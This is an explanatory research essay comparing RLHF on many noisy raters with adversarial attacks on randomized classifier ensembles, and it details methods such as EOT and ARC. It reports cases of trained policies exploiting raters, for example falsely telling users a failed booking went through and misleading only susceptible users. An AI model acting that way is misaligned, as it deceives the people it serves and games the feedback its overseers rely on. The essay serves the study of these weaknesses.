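# Training AI on the averaged approval of many noisy raters, compared with attacks on randomized classifier ensembles

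## Raters, randomized classifiers and the comparison between them

Developers train AI language models partly on approval. After a model has learned to predict text, people or other AI models judge its responses, and further training makes it give more of the kinds of response they approve of. The judges make mistakes and disagree, and developers usually combine their judgments into a single training signal.

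Research on image classifiers has studied a similar system. Some classifiers label each image with a model picked at random from a set, so an attacker cannot know which model to fool. Attackers have often beaten randomized defenses anyway, by tuning the image against the average behavior of the whole system. A language model trained on its raters' average approval is also optimized against an average, so it may find responses that fool the typical rater or a susceptible few. The raters' mistakes and disagreements may or may not offer some protection.

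### From ratings to a trained model

A *rater* is a person or AI model whose judgment of a response is used in training, such as a paid annotator, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or an AI judge. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing responses. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response.

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model first gets some training on human-written answers. Raters then see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes, and the rater chose the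 second. Comparing responses is easier than writing an ideal one or scoring each response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early use of RLHF on language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a number r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

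P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula uses one r for all raters, as though they all judged in the same way, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the result.

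In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well. The quantity to maximize is

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

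Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained policies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and collected new ratings of the latest policy in every round.

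All of these methods reinforce whatever raises the rating. Much of what they reinforce is real improvement, but some of it may be an *exploit*, a feature of a response that raises its rating without making it better by the standard the rater ought to apply. In one setting that Williams and colleagues built, users could not see that a booking tool had failed, and the policy learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

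### Adversarial examples and randomized classifiers

The classic illustration of an attack on a classifier uses a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs, had labeled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked out which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved each value that way by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet labeled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. Each change has little effect on its own, but an image has so many pixel values that the small effects add up. An *adversarial example* is an input like this one, which is close to the original by some measure of distance but misclassified.

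The attack depends on knowing how the classifier will react to each nudge. A randomized defense is meant to make that reaction unpredictable by adding randomness when the image is classified. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined a defense that rescales every image by a random amount and then pads it with blank pixels to a fixed size. Nudges that suit one size and position of the panda land in the wrong places for another, so a single random draw gives an attacker misleading information about which nudges will work. Athalye and colleagues broke the defense with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the image against the average of many draws.

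A *randomized ensemble* puts the chance in the choice of classifier. It holds a set of models and answers each query with one member drawn at random, and in the definition that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses, the draw does not depend on the image. Suppose the set has three members with equal chances, and an altered panda fools two of them. The ensemble then gets that image wrong two times in three. This fraction is the *expected loss*, and for an altered image x′ and M members it is

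p₁·[member 1 is wrong on x′] + … + p_M·[member M is wrong on x′]

where each p is the chance of drawing that member, and each bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, assume an attacker who knows every member and every probability, but not the draw. The attacker may move the image no further than a fixed distance ε, and looks within that distance for the x′ with the highest expected loss.

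Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on that the same adversarial example often fools networks with different designs or training data. This gave reason to doubt the argument for ensembles, which is that an attacker should find it harder to fool several models at once than to fool one.

### What "noisy raters" can mean

Raters often disagree. When the researchers in Ziegler's team each picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired raters less often, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. One cannot tell from such figures why people disagree, and the reason matters a great deal for a policy trained to maximize approval.

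When several teachers mark the same essays, one might misread a paragraph and give a B to an essay she would have given an A at another time. This is *redrawn noise*, error that is drawn afresh at each judgment. Another teacher might always mark down essays in the first person, while a colleague likes them. This is *rater heterogeneity*, a stable difference between raters in what they value or what fools them. Nearly all the teachers might also give a little extra credit for neat handwriting without meaning to. This is a *shared weakness*, a persistent error common to most raters. A *persistent error* recurs whenever the same kind of response comes up, so a policy, like a student, can learn to trigger it.

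Averaging affects these differently. If redrawn noise typically shifts a mark by one grade, the average of 100 independent marks is off by only about a tenth of a grade. A handwriting bonus of a third of a grade stays a third of a grade however many teachers mark the essay. The dislike of first-person writing also affects the average, in proportion to the share of teachers who hold it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write down a similar split for people who label data:

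error = β (item) + ρ (annotator) + σ (occasion)

Here σ covers temporary causes such as fatigue and distraction, ρ covers one annotator's lasting tendencies, and β covers items that are hard for everyone. The match with the essay markers is close but not exact. An item can be hard because it is so ambiguous that labels vary in every direction, which a policy cannot exploit. Annotators share a weakness only where their mistakes tend in the same direction.

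The term for temporary causes may also not average out completely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses raters who judge differently under different conditions. If tired raters skim long answers and approve them, the error recurs whenever a tired rater gets a long answer, so part of it remains in the average even though each rater's tiredness is temporary.

Raters can also disagree without any of them being wrong. For tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive, Chew and colleagues let the right answer vary from person to person. A response that meets one rater's unusual but honest standard has earned that rater's approval. Such disagreement seems to be common in the data that developers train on. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation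 error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

The estimated size of each component also depends on which labels count as errors. Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. When they treated the consensus label as correct, errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between trials (0.22). When they instead counted only the labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). The numbers themselves probably don't carry over to rating a chatbot's answers, because the study had only four annotators and judging logical inference is a different task.

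Ziegler and colleagues found what looks like a shared weakness among raters in actual training. They trained a policy on 60,000 human comparisons to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for the posts and 84% for the articles. The researchers thought this was probably because some raters looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries accurate (26 of 30 for the posts, 29 of 30 for the articles), so the policy wasn't purely exploiting the raters. But the raters applied a cruder standard than the researchers intended, and the policy learned to meet that standard.

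### Where the two systems match and where they differ

| Randomized ensemble | Training on ratings |
|---|---|
| Ensemble member: one classifier in the set | Rater: one person or AI judge in the population |
| Random draw of the member that answers | Assignment of a rater to a response |
| Altered input: an image changed to cause a wrong label | Altered response: an answer changed to win a higher rating |
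| Expected loss: the chance that a randomly drawn member is wrong | Mean approval: the expected rating from a randomly drawn rater |

The training process takes the attacker's place, and it needs no ill intent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay that applies ideas from adversarial attacks to AI training, argues that when a system learns from an overseer's feedback, training partly optimizes for exploiting the overseer. The essay adds that the adversary may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process".

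An attacker with full access to a neural network can compute how each small change to the input will change the output. Training can't compute this for human raters. It can only show them responses and record their verdicts, so it has to find improvements by trial and error. This handicap may be smaller than it sounds. The policies of Williams and colleagues started from a model with safety training and found better-rated behavior through random sampling alone, yet harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds.

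Developers often train the policy on a reward model fitted to the raters' judgments, and a randomized ensemble has no equivalent. An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Any randomness in who judged which responses came earlier, when developers collected the comparisons. The reward model also has its own faults, so a policy may find responses that exploit them but would not fool any rater.

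The largest difference may be that there is no fixed limit on how far a response can change. The distance ε restricts an attacker to images that still plainly show a panda, and Athalye and colleagues remark that with unlimited distortion any classifier should fail completely. The KL penalty in RLHF discourages large changes, but a large enough gain in score will outweigh it. Because the altered image still shows a panda, any new label must be a mistake, and every rise in expected loss is a success for the attacker. A freely rewritten answer may be better than the original, so a rise in mean approval does not by itself show whether any rater was fooled.

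The comparison leaves two questions. The first is whether averaging pushes training towards exploits that work on typical raters. Williams and colleagues give a reason to expect this: a policy that has no information about who will judge it can learn only tricks that raise approval on average across the whole population. A policy with a *rater cue*, meaning information about who will judge its response, can also learn tricks that work only on some raters. In their experiments, such a policy learned to mislead susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total, while it treated the rest properly.

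Whether randomness protects against exploitation must depend a good deal on how far the raters' weaknesses overlap. The randomness can come from the noise redrawn in each judgment or from the random choice of which rater sees which response. Choosing at random among classifiers with the same blind spot gives no protection, and neither would choosing at random among teachers who all like neat handwriting.

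## Attacking the average output of a randomized classifier

### Why random transformations looked like a defense

The attack on the panda photograph took a single step, but stronger attacks take many small ones. At each step the attacker computes the *gradient*, which lists how fast the classifier's error, or *loss*, rises as each pixel value increases. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the image is now more than the allowed distance ε from the original, the attacker brings it back within that distance. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and most of the attacks below are versions of it.

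Random transformations disrupt PGD because each gradient is computed with a different randomly drawn transformation. With the rescaling and padding defense, the gradient for a pixel may change sign from one step to the next, and the classifier draws another transformation when it labels the final image.

The paper that introduced that defense reports a test with images optimized against a small, fixed set of rescaling and padding patterns. The classifier still got 32.8% of them right. The paper calls an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible" and says it might not converge.

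Athalye and colleagues thought this gave a false sense of security. They use the term *obfuscated gradients* for defenses designed so that the attacker can't get a useful gradient, even though images that fool the classifier may still exist close by. A defense can do this by adding randomness, or by rounding pixel values so that tiny changes have no effect. One symptom they list is that random search finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none. In that case the gradient attack is failing, and the classifier may be no safer than before.

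### Expectation over transformation

EOT began as a way to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and a classifier labeled it a rifle in 82% of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Camera angle and lighting change from photo to photo, much as a randomized defense changes its transformation, so the researchers optimized the pattern for its average effect over many simulated angles and lighting conditions.

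The same method works on a classifier f that applies a random transformation t to each image. The attacker looks for the altered image x′, within distance ε of the original, that maximizes the average loss

J(x′) = E_t[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and E_t is the average over all transformations, weighted by their probabilities. There are usually too many transformations to compute J exactly. But the attacker can estimate its gradient, because the gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient:

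∇E_t[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

Suppose there are only two transformations, equally likely. Raising one pixel value by a unit raises the loss by 3 under one of them and lowers it by 1 under the other. The average loss then rises by (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is also the average of the two slopes. (The identity depends on the defense drawing t without regard to the image, as these defenses do.) So the attacker never needs to know which transformation the classifier will draw next. Samples from the same distribution are enough:

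1. Start from the original image.
2. Draw m transformations at random.
3. Apply each one to the current image, run the classifier, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
4. Average the m gradients.
5. Move every pixel one small step in the direction of its average slope, and bring the image back within ε if necessary.
6. Return to step 2 with new draws, and stop after a set number of rounds.

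The new draws in step 6 help keep the image from overfitting to particular patterns. The designers of the rescaling defense had also attacked several patterns at once, but they used the same few throughout, and Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images overfitted to those patterns.

### What the sampling costs

Suppose that for one pixel the true average slope is 0.1, and the slopes from individual draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the right sign only 54% of the time. The standard error of an average of m draws is 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Averaging 100 draws brings the standard error down to 0.1, as large as the slope itself, and gives the right sign 84% of the time. With 400 draws, the standard error is 0.05 and the sign is right 98% of the time.

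The attacker can also spread the draws over many steps, since errors in one step partly cancel errors in the next. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for this kind of search. After T steps the remaining error is of the order of

1/T + σ/√T

where σ is the spread of the gradient estimates. A larger σ slows the search, but the error still shrinks towards zero. The result assumes a smooth problem with a single peak, which a neural network doesn't offer, so it is only a rough guide.

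Randomness of this kind makes an attack slower, but the image that maximizes the average loss is the same however noisy the estimates are. This is why Athalye and colleagues don't count a slow attack as a sign of robustness. In their view, a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. Redrawn noise in ratings should work the same way, since it makes training need more ratings without changing which responses have the highest mean approval.

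A wider range of transformations can also change which altered images succeed. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced the turtle, found that an image that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling generally needs a larger alteration than one that must survive only rotation. If the alteration needed is larger than the limit ε allows, no amount of sampling will find it.

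### Defenses that fell to averaging, and some that fell without it

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, though only some of those used randomness. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Against the rescaling defense, EOT cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off some of the network's units at random, also fell to 0% when the attack averaged ten draws per step. A stricter test of both defenses counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0.0% for the rescaling defense and below 10% for activation pruning. Images tuned to the average therefore fooled almost every draw, so the draws had largely the same weaknesses.

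Later defenses used much more randomness. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), from 2019, picks transformations from a large pool, such as blurring, cropping, added noise and color shifts, and applies them in random order and at random strengths. Its designers reported that its accuracy under attack was 24 times that of earlier defenses. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers attacked BaRT by training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and taking gradients through the imitation.

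Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and found the imitations poor. A crop, for example, can move a pixel a long way across the image, but the imitating network could move it only about ten pixels. The classifier kept 52% accuracy under the original style of attack, which relied on the imitations, but only 25% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed. Even assuming that the transformations did nothing worked better than using the imitations, leaving 36% accuracy.

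They then built the strongest defense of this type they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning their strengths automatically. On Imagenette, a ten-category set of photographs, its accuracy was 89.0% without an attack and 70.8% under ordinary EOT, so it appeared robust. Their improved attack cut accuracy to 6.3%. Much of the gain came from handling the noise better. The attack averages the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, which makes the gradients less noisy, and it combines several running averages of past steps. Without those running averages, accuracy fell only to 51%.

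The improved attack made less difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where it left accuracy at 29.9%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary EOT. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked the original kind of BaRT on the same dataset with EOT and a running average. Accuracy was 3.4% with one transformation per image, 15% with five and 43.5% with ten. The extra transformations may have given real protection, or the attack may just have needed more computation than the researchers allowed for.

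Many randomized defenses can be broken without expectation over transformation (EOT). In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, using only one random draw per step. With more steps or smaller ones, these attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against the rescaling defense, 200 gradient computations were as effective as 30,000 with EOT.

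They also tested a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. An attack limited to 50 gradients fooled the classifier on every image, whether it took ten steps of five draws or fifty steps of one draw. EOT helped only with heavier noise. In one such test, with 1,000 gradients per image, it raised the attack's success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%. This suggests that when a developer trains on ratings, redrawn noise may average out with only one rating per response, given many responses and many small updates.

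### Robustness and invariance to the defense's own randomness

Heavy randomization also makes the classifier less accurate, so designers usually train it on transformed images until it is *invariant*, meaning it gives the same answer whatever the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defense, because an attacker can ignore a transformation that no longer affects the answer.

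Their worked example uses one number instead of an image. Each example x comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier simply reads off the sign of x, and an attacker can shift x by up to ε towards the wrong side. The defense adds a random number θ from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Training on the shifted numbers then teaches the classifier to subtract the mean shift of 1, and finally a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give these results:

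| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained on shifted numbers | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, and by that measure the random shift helps. But the classifier with the shift gets fewer examples right under attack than the undefended one. The surviving share rises only because the shift already causes many of the errors that the attack would have caused. This apparent robustness disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy.

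The same thing happened with real images. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette photographs and retrained the classifier on the transformed images. Its ordinary accuracy rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Developers who average several ratings of each response are doing something like the majority vote in the table, which improves the signal but removes whatever obstacle the noise posed to exploitation.

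### Diffusion-based purification

Recent work has concentrated on a more elaborate defense called diffusion-based purification. It adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noise should drown out the attacker's alterations, and the generator should restore a clean photograph for the classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, reached 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in its designers' tests.

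An attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, and computing them takes so much memory that some evaluations used approximations instead (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024). *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended PGD with EOT after finding that it beat AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that two re-evaluations of DiffPure found its accuracy to be about 46%.

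Accuracy under attack has since fallen a little further. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients, averaged them over 20 random draws per step, and judged each altered image by the classifier's average output over 50 purifications. A DiffPure-type defense kept 42.75% accuracy. A purifier that uses a different kind of generator, an energy-based model, kept only 6.08%.

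In *DiffBreak* (2024, revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in the earlier programs for computing these gradients. After fixing the errors, they purified each altered CIFAR-10 image ten times. DiffPure got all ten right for only 17.19% of images, while a majority vote was right for 39.45%, close to the figure from Du and colleagues. The all-ten score matters when an attacker can resubmit an image. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that such an attacker benefits from randomness, because a classifier that gets an image right 90% of the time gets it right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A policy in training needs high approval on average, so the majority vote is probably the closer parallel.

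The remaining 39% depended on the kind of alteration. The defense's noise tends to drown out changes to individual pixels, so Kassis and colleagues changed neighboring pixels together, in smooth patterns that survive the noise. Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3%. This attack limits how different the image looks rather than how far each pixel moves, so the result isn't quite comparable with those of attacks that limit each pixel's change. But a ratings-trained policy has no per-pixel limit either, and it too would do best with exploits that work regardless of the noise.

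Researchers disagree about how well averaging gradients works. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that gradients from different draws can conflict, which makes their average a poor guide, so their attack targets the vulnerable draws instead. Kassis and colleagues reran that attack with corrected gradients and found no real advantage over the standard attack. It did better by 3 images out of 256 on DiffPure and clearly worse on a second defense.

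Liu and Wei raise the more basic objection that EOT attacks the average output, while the classifier labels the image with a single new draw. In their experiments, a purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under plain PGD and 59.3% under EOT, but only 23.7% when they fixed the random draw and let the attacker use it. The EOT alterations correlated at just 0.17 with the best alterations for a particular draw. Lucas and colleagues had credited most of DiffPure's robustness to the denoising, which is nearly the opposite view, because it kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. Their attack was probably too weak, since later attacks have brought the 88% down considerably.

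So hiding the random draw protects the classifier from an attacker who would otherwise know it. A policy can't predict a rater's brief lapse of attention, but a cue about the rater may reveal part of the draw.

### Attackers who see only the output

Human raters give verdicts but no gradients, so training on their ratings is closer to attacks that only query a classifier. Randomness helps more against these attacks. Gao and colleagues, in their plain-language account *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, accept that it hinders an attacker with few queries. With more queries, the attacker can again average out the randomness. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested an attack that repeats each query and averages the answers. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defense and 70% against two others. The paper's own defense, which randomly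 rescales the classifier's scores, held up better.

Randomness also did little to protect AI agents that take images of web-shop pages as input. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an attacker who knew which defense was in use cut accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1% against random noise, and from 40.0% to 8.3% against JPEG compression, which involves no randomness. The test used only 60 pages, so the difference between 12.1% and 8.3% could easily be due to chance.

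*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead gives the classifier's visible scores a consistent bias that points the attacker in the wrong direction. Averaging removes variance but not this bias, and the defense kept its performance against expectation over transformation (EOT). A persistent error in ratings is the same kind of bias, and it steers the developer's own training in the wrong direction.

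## When a random choice among different classifiers protects

Random rescaling failed as a defense because one altered image could fool the classifier under nearly every draw. A randomized ensemble might do better if its members have different weaknesses, since the attacker must choose one image before the draw. Researchers have worked out exactly when this helps, and have found that the usual test of such an ensemble, attacking the average, can make it look much safer than it is.

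### The argument from game theory

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated defense as a game in which a designer picks a classifier, an attacker alters its inputs, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker also incurs a small penalty for altering images, so it alters one only when it has a reason to. For classifiers with two possible labels, they proved that the two sides can't both settle on a single best strategy. Whenever the designer adapts the classifier to the current attack, a different attack works better. This is a problem for *adversarial training*, the standard defense, in which designers train a classifier on images altered to fool it.

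In this game, a designer can always improve on a single classifier by randomizing. The designer finds the best attack on that classifier, finds a second classifier that does best on the attacked images, and then picks between the two at random, choosing the first most of the time.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small set of points, eight of which an attacker can push across the classifier's boundary. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. With an even mixture of two classifiers, two of the original attacks still always work, and the other six work half the time. The mixture also creates three new attacks that work half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

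Pinot and colleagues' practical method, boosted adversarial training, makes a two-member ensemble. The first member gets adversarial training, and the second gets ordinary training on images that fool the first. In the reported tests, the ensemble drew the first member 80% of the time. Under attack, it kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it kept 40%, compared with 26%. The test seemed strict because, with only two members, they could compute the average loss exactly, so sampling error did not weaken their attack.

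### The matching-penny gap

In a simple example, an image is a point on a map, and classifiers A and B both label it correctly. A switches to the wrong label once the point has moved 0.9 east, and B once it has moved 0.9 north. The ensemble picks A or B at random with equal probability, and the attacker can move the point a distance of up to 1 in any direction.

The attacker can fool A by moving the point 1 east, or B by moving it 1 north. Fooling both takes 0.9 east and 0.9 north, which is a distance of √(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27, more than the budget allows. So the attacker can fool only one classifier, and the ensemble gives the wrong label only half the time.

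Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this advantage with the *matching-penny gap*. The name comes from a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so anyone who plays predictably loses. For an image x,

gap(x) = V(x) − S(x)

where V(x) is the share of members that the attacker can fool separately, using a different alteration for each if necessary, and S(x) is the largest share that one alteration can fool. Both shares count each member by its probability of being drawn. In the example V is 1 and S is ½, so the gap is ½.

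The gap determines how robust the ensemble is. *Adversarial risk* is the chance of an error on a random image after the attacker has altered it in the most damaging way allowed. The result takes three steps:

1. On each image, the ensemble's chance of error is the share of members that the chosen alteration fools. The attacker's best choice makes this S(x), so the ensemble's risk is the average of S(x) over all images.
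2. A single member's risk is the share of images on which the attacker can fool that member. Averaging this over the members gives the average of V(x) over all images.
3. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves the average gap.

Therefore

ensemble's risk = members' average risk − average gap

In the example, this is ½ = 1 − ½. The gap is never negative, so a random choice never does worse than its members do on average.

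A random choice among classifiers can still do worse than the best one. It does better only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the classifiers' average risk and the best one's risk. Suppose an attacker can fool one classifier on 40% of images and another on 60%. If each is chosen half the time, their average risk is 50%, so the average gap must exceed 10 percentage points for the random choice to beat the first classifier.

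Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe both extremes. At one extreme, a circle around the image marks how far the attacker can move it, and there is a classifier for every direction, each with a boundary that just touches the circle. The attacker can fool any one classifier, but only by moving the image to the single point where that classifier's boundary touches the circle. If the ensemble picks a classifier uniformly at random, its risk is 0, although every member has a risk of 1. At the other extreme, the members' boundaries are parallel, so any move that crosses a farther boundary also crosses the nearer ones. The gap is then always zero, and the designer might as well use the best member alone.

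Most cases lie between these. In the two-classifier example, if the angle between the weak directions is φ, fooling both classifiers takes a move of 0.9/cos(φ/2), which is 0.90 when the directions coincide, 1.04 at 60 degrees and 1.80 at 120 degrees. When the directions are opposite, no move fools both. With a budget of 1, an attacker can fool either classifier but not both once the angle exceeds about 52 degrees.

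The attacker's budget, meaning how far it can move the point, matters just as much. With perpendicular weak directions, an attacker who can move the point less than 0.9 can't fool either classifier, and one who can move it 1.27 can fool both. The gap is one half for budgets between these distances and zero for budgets outside them. A policy in training has no such budget, so differences between raters may protect reliably only where whatever fools one rater lowers another's approval.

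### Why averaging the loss can miss an attack

The share of ensemble members that give a wrong label changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Attackers using expectation over transformation (EOT) instead maximize the average of a smooth loss that rises as each classifier gets closer to a mistake.

In the example, moving east raises A's loss and moving north raises B's loss equally fast. The average gradient therefore points northeast, and the attack follows it until the budget runs out, 0.71 east and 0.71 north of the start. Neither classifier makes a mistake until 0.9. With the usual loss for two labels, log(1 + e^−m), where m is the distance left to a classifier's boundary, the two options compare as follows:

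| Where the attack ends | Average loss | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 east | 0.54 | A |
| 0.71 east and 0.71 north | 0.60 | neither |

The attack has found the highest average loss, and it has failed. A better optimizer would fail in the same way.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag proved a general version of this for linear classifiers with two labels. At every step, the averaged attack makes the same move as an ordinary attack on one imaginary classifier, whose weights are a weighted average of the members' weights. This classifier may be unlike any in the ensemble. In the example, its weak direction is northeast.

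They also constructed a case in which the averaged attack never moves the image. Two classifiers have exactly opposite weak directions, and the image lies midway between their boundaries. The two gradients cancel, although moving the image in either of those directions would fool one of the classifiers.

Averaging therefore becomes unreliable when the members' weaknesses differ, and those are the ensembles for which designers claim the most protection.

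### Attacking the members one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for this situation and called it ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. For linear classifiers it works as follows:

1. Sort the members by their probability of being drawn, with the likeliest first.
2. For the next member in the list, find the shortest route across its boundary.
3. If that boundary is within reach, add enough of this direction to the current alteration to fool the member, even after rescaling the total to the full budget.
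4. Keep the new alteration if it fools at least as large a share of the ensemble as the old one did. Then return to step 2.

In the example, ARC first moves the point 1 east, which fools A. It then tries moving it 0.99 north and 0.11 east instead, which fools B but no longer fools A. The ensemble is wrong half the time either way, and the attacker can't do better with this budget.

For linear classifiers with two labels, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if every member labels the original image correctly and some allowed alteration would fool at least one of them, ARC finds such an alteration. They did not prove that it finds the most damaging one. In the example, a budget of 1.3 would be just enough to fool both classifiers. ARC's formulas would give a point 0.52 east and 1.19 north, which fools only B, whereas the averaged attack would go northeast and fool both. A careful tester would probably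 run both attacks.

For neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current image, takes a small step, and repeats. The table gives accuracy under attack for three ensembles and, for comparison, a single adversarially trained network. ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 are standard image-recognition networks, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Ensemble | Averaged attack | ARC | Single network |
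|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-20s, boosted adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Two ResNet-18s, boosted adversarial training, ImageNet | 35.9% | 19.5% | 24.3% |
| Three ResNet-20s, diversified training, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 14.9% | 45.7% |

The first ensemble seemed about 15 points more robust than the single network under the averaged attack, but it was 5 points less robust under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested boosted adversarial training with five kinds of network and on four datasets, and the ensemble was worse than the single network under ARC every time. When they varied the probabilities of the two members, the best choice was always to use only the first.

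Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about the 61.1%. The ensemble drew its first member about 90% of the time, and that member was the single network in the last column, which an attacker can fool on 54.3% of images. An attacker who targeted only that network would cause an error at least 0.9 × 54.3% = 48.9% of the time, so the ensemble's true accuracy couldn't be much above 51%.

More effort did not make the averaged attack stronger. The ensemble's measured accuracy rose slightly, to 62.8% when the attack started from a random point and 63.0% when it started from ten random points in turn. The restarts were guaranteed to find an average loss at least as high as one random start did, but they did not fool a larger share of the members.

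The ensemble in the last row came from DVERGE, a training method meant to give each network different weaknesses. Images altered to fool one of the three networks fooled that network every time, but the other two still got about 87% of them right, which suggested that the method had worked. If no alteration could fool more than one network, the ensemble would have kept at least 67% accuracy. ARC cut its accuracy to 14.9%, so a single alteration fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. The average gap was therefore at most 0.15.

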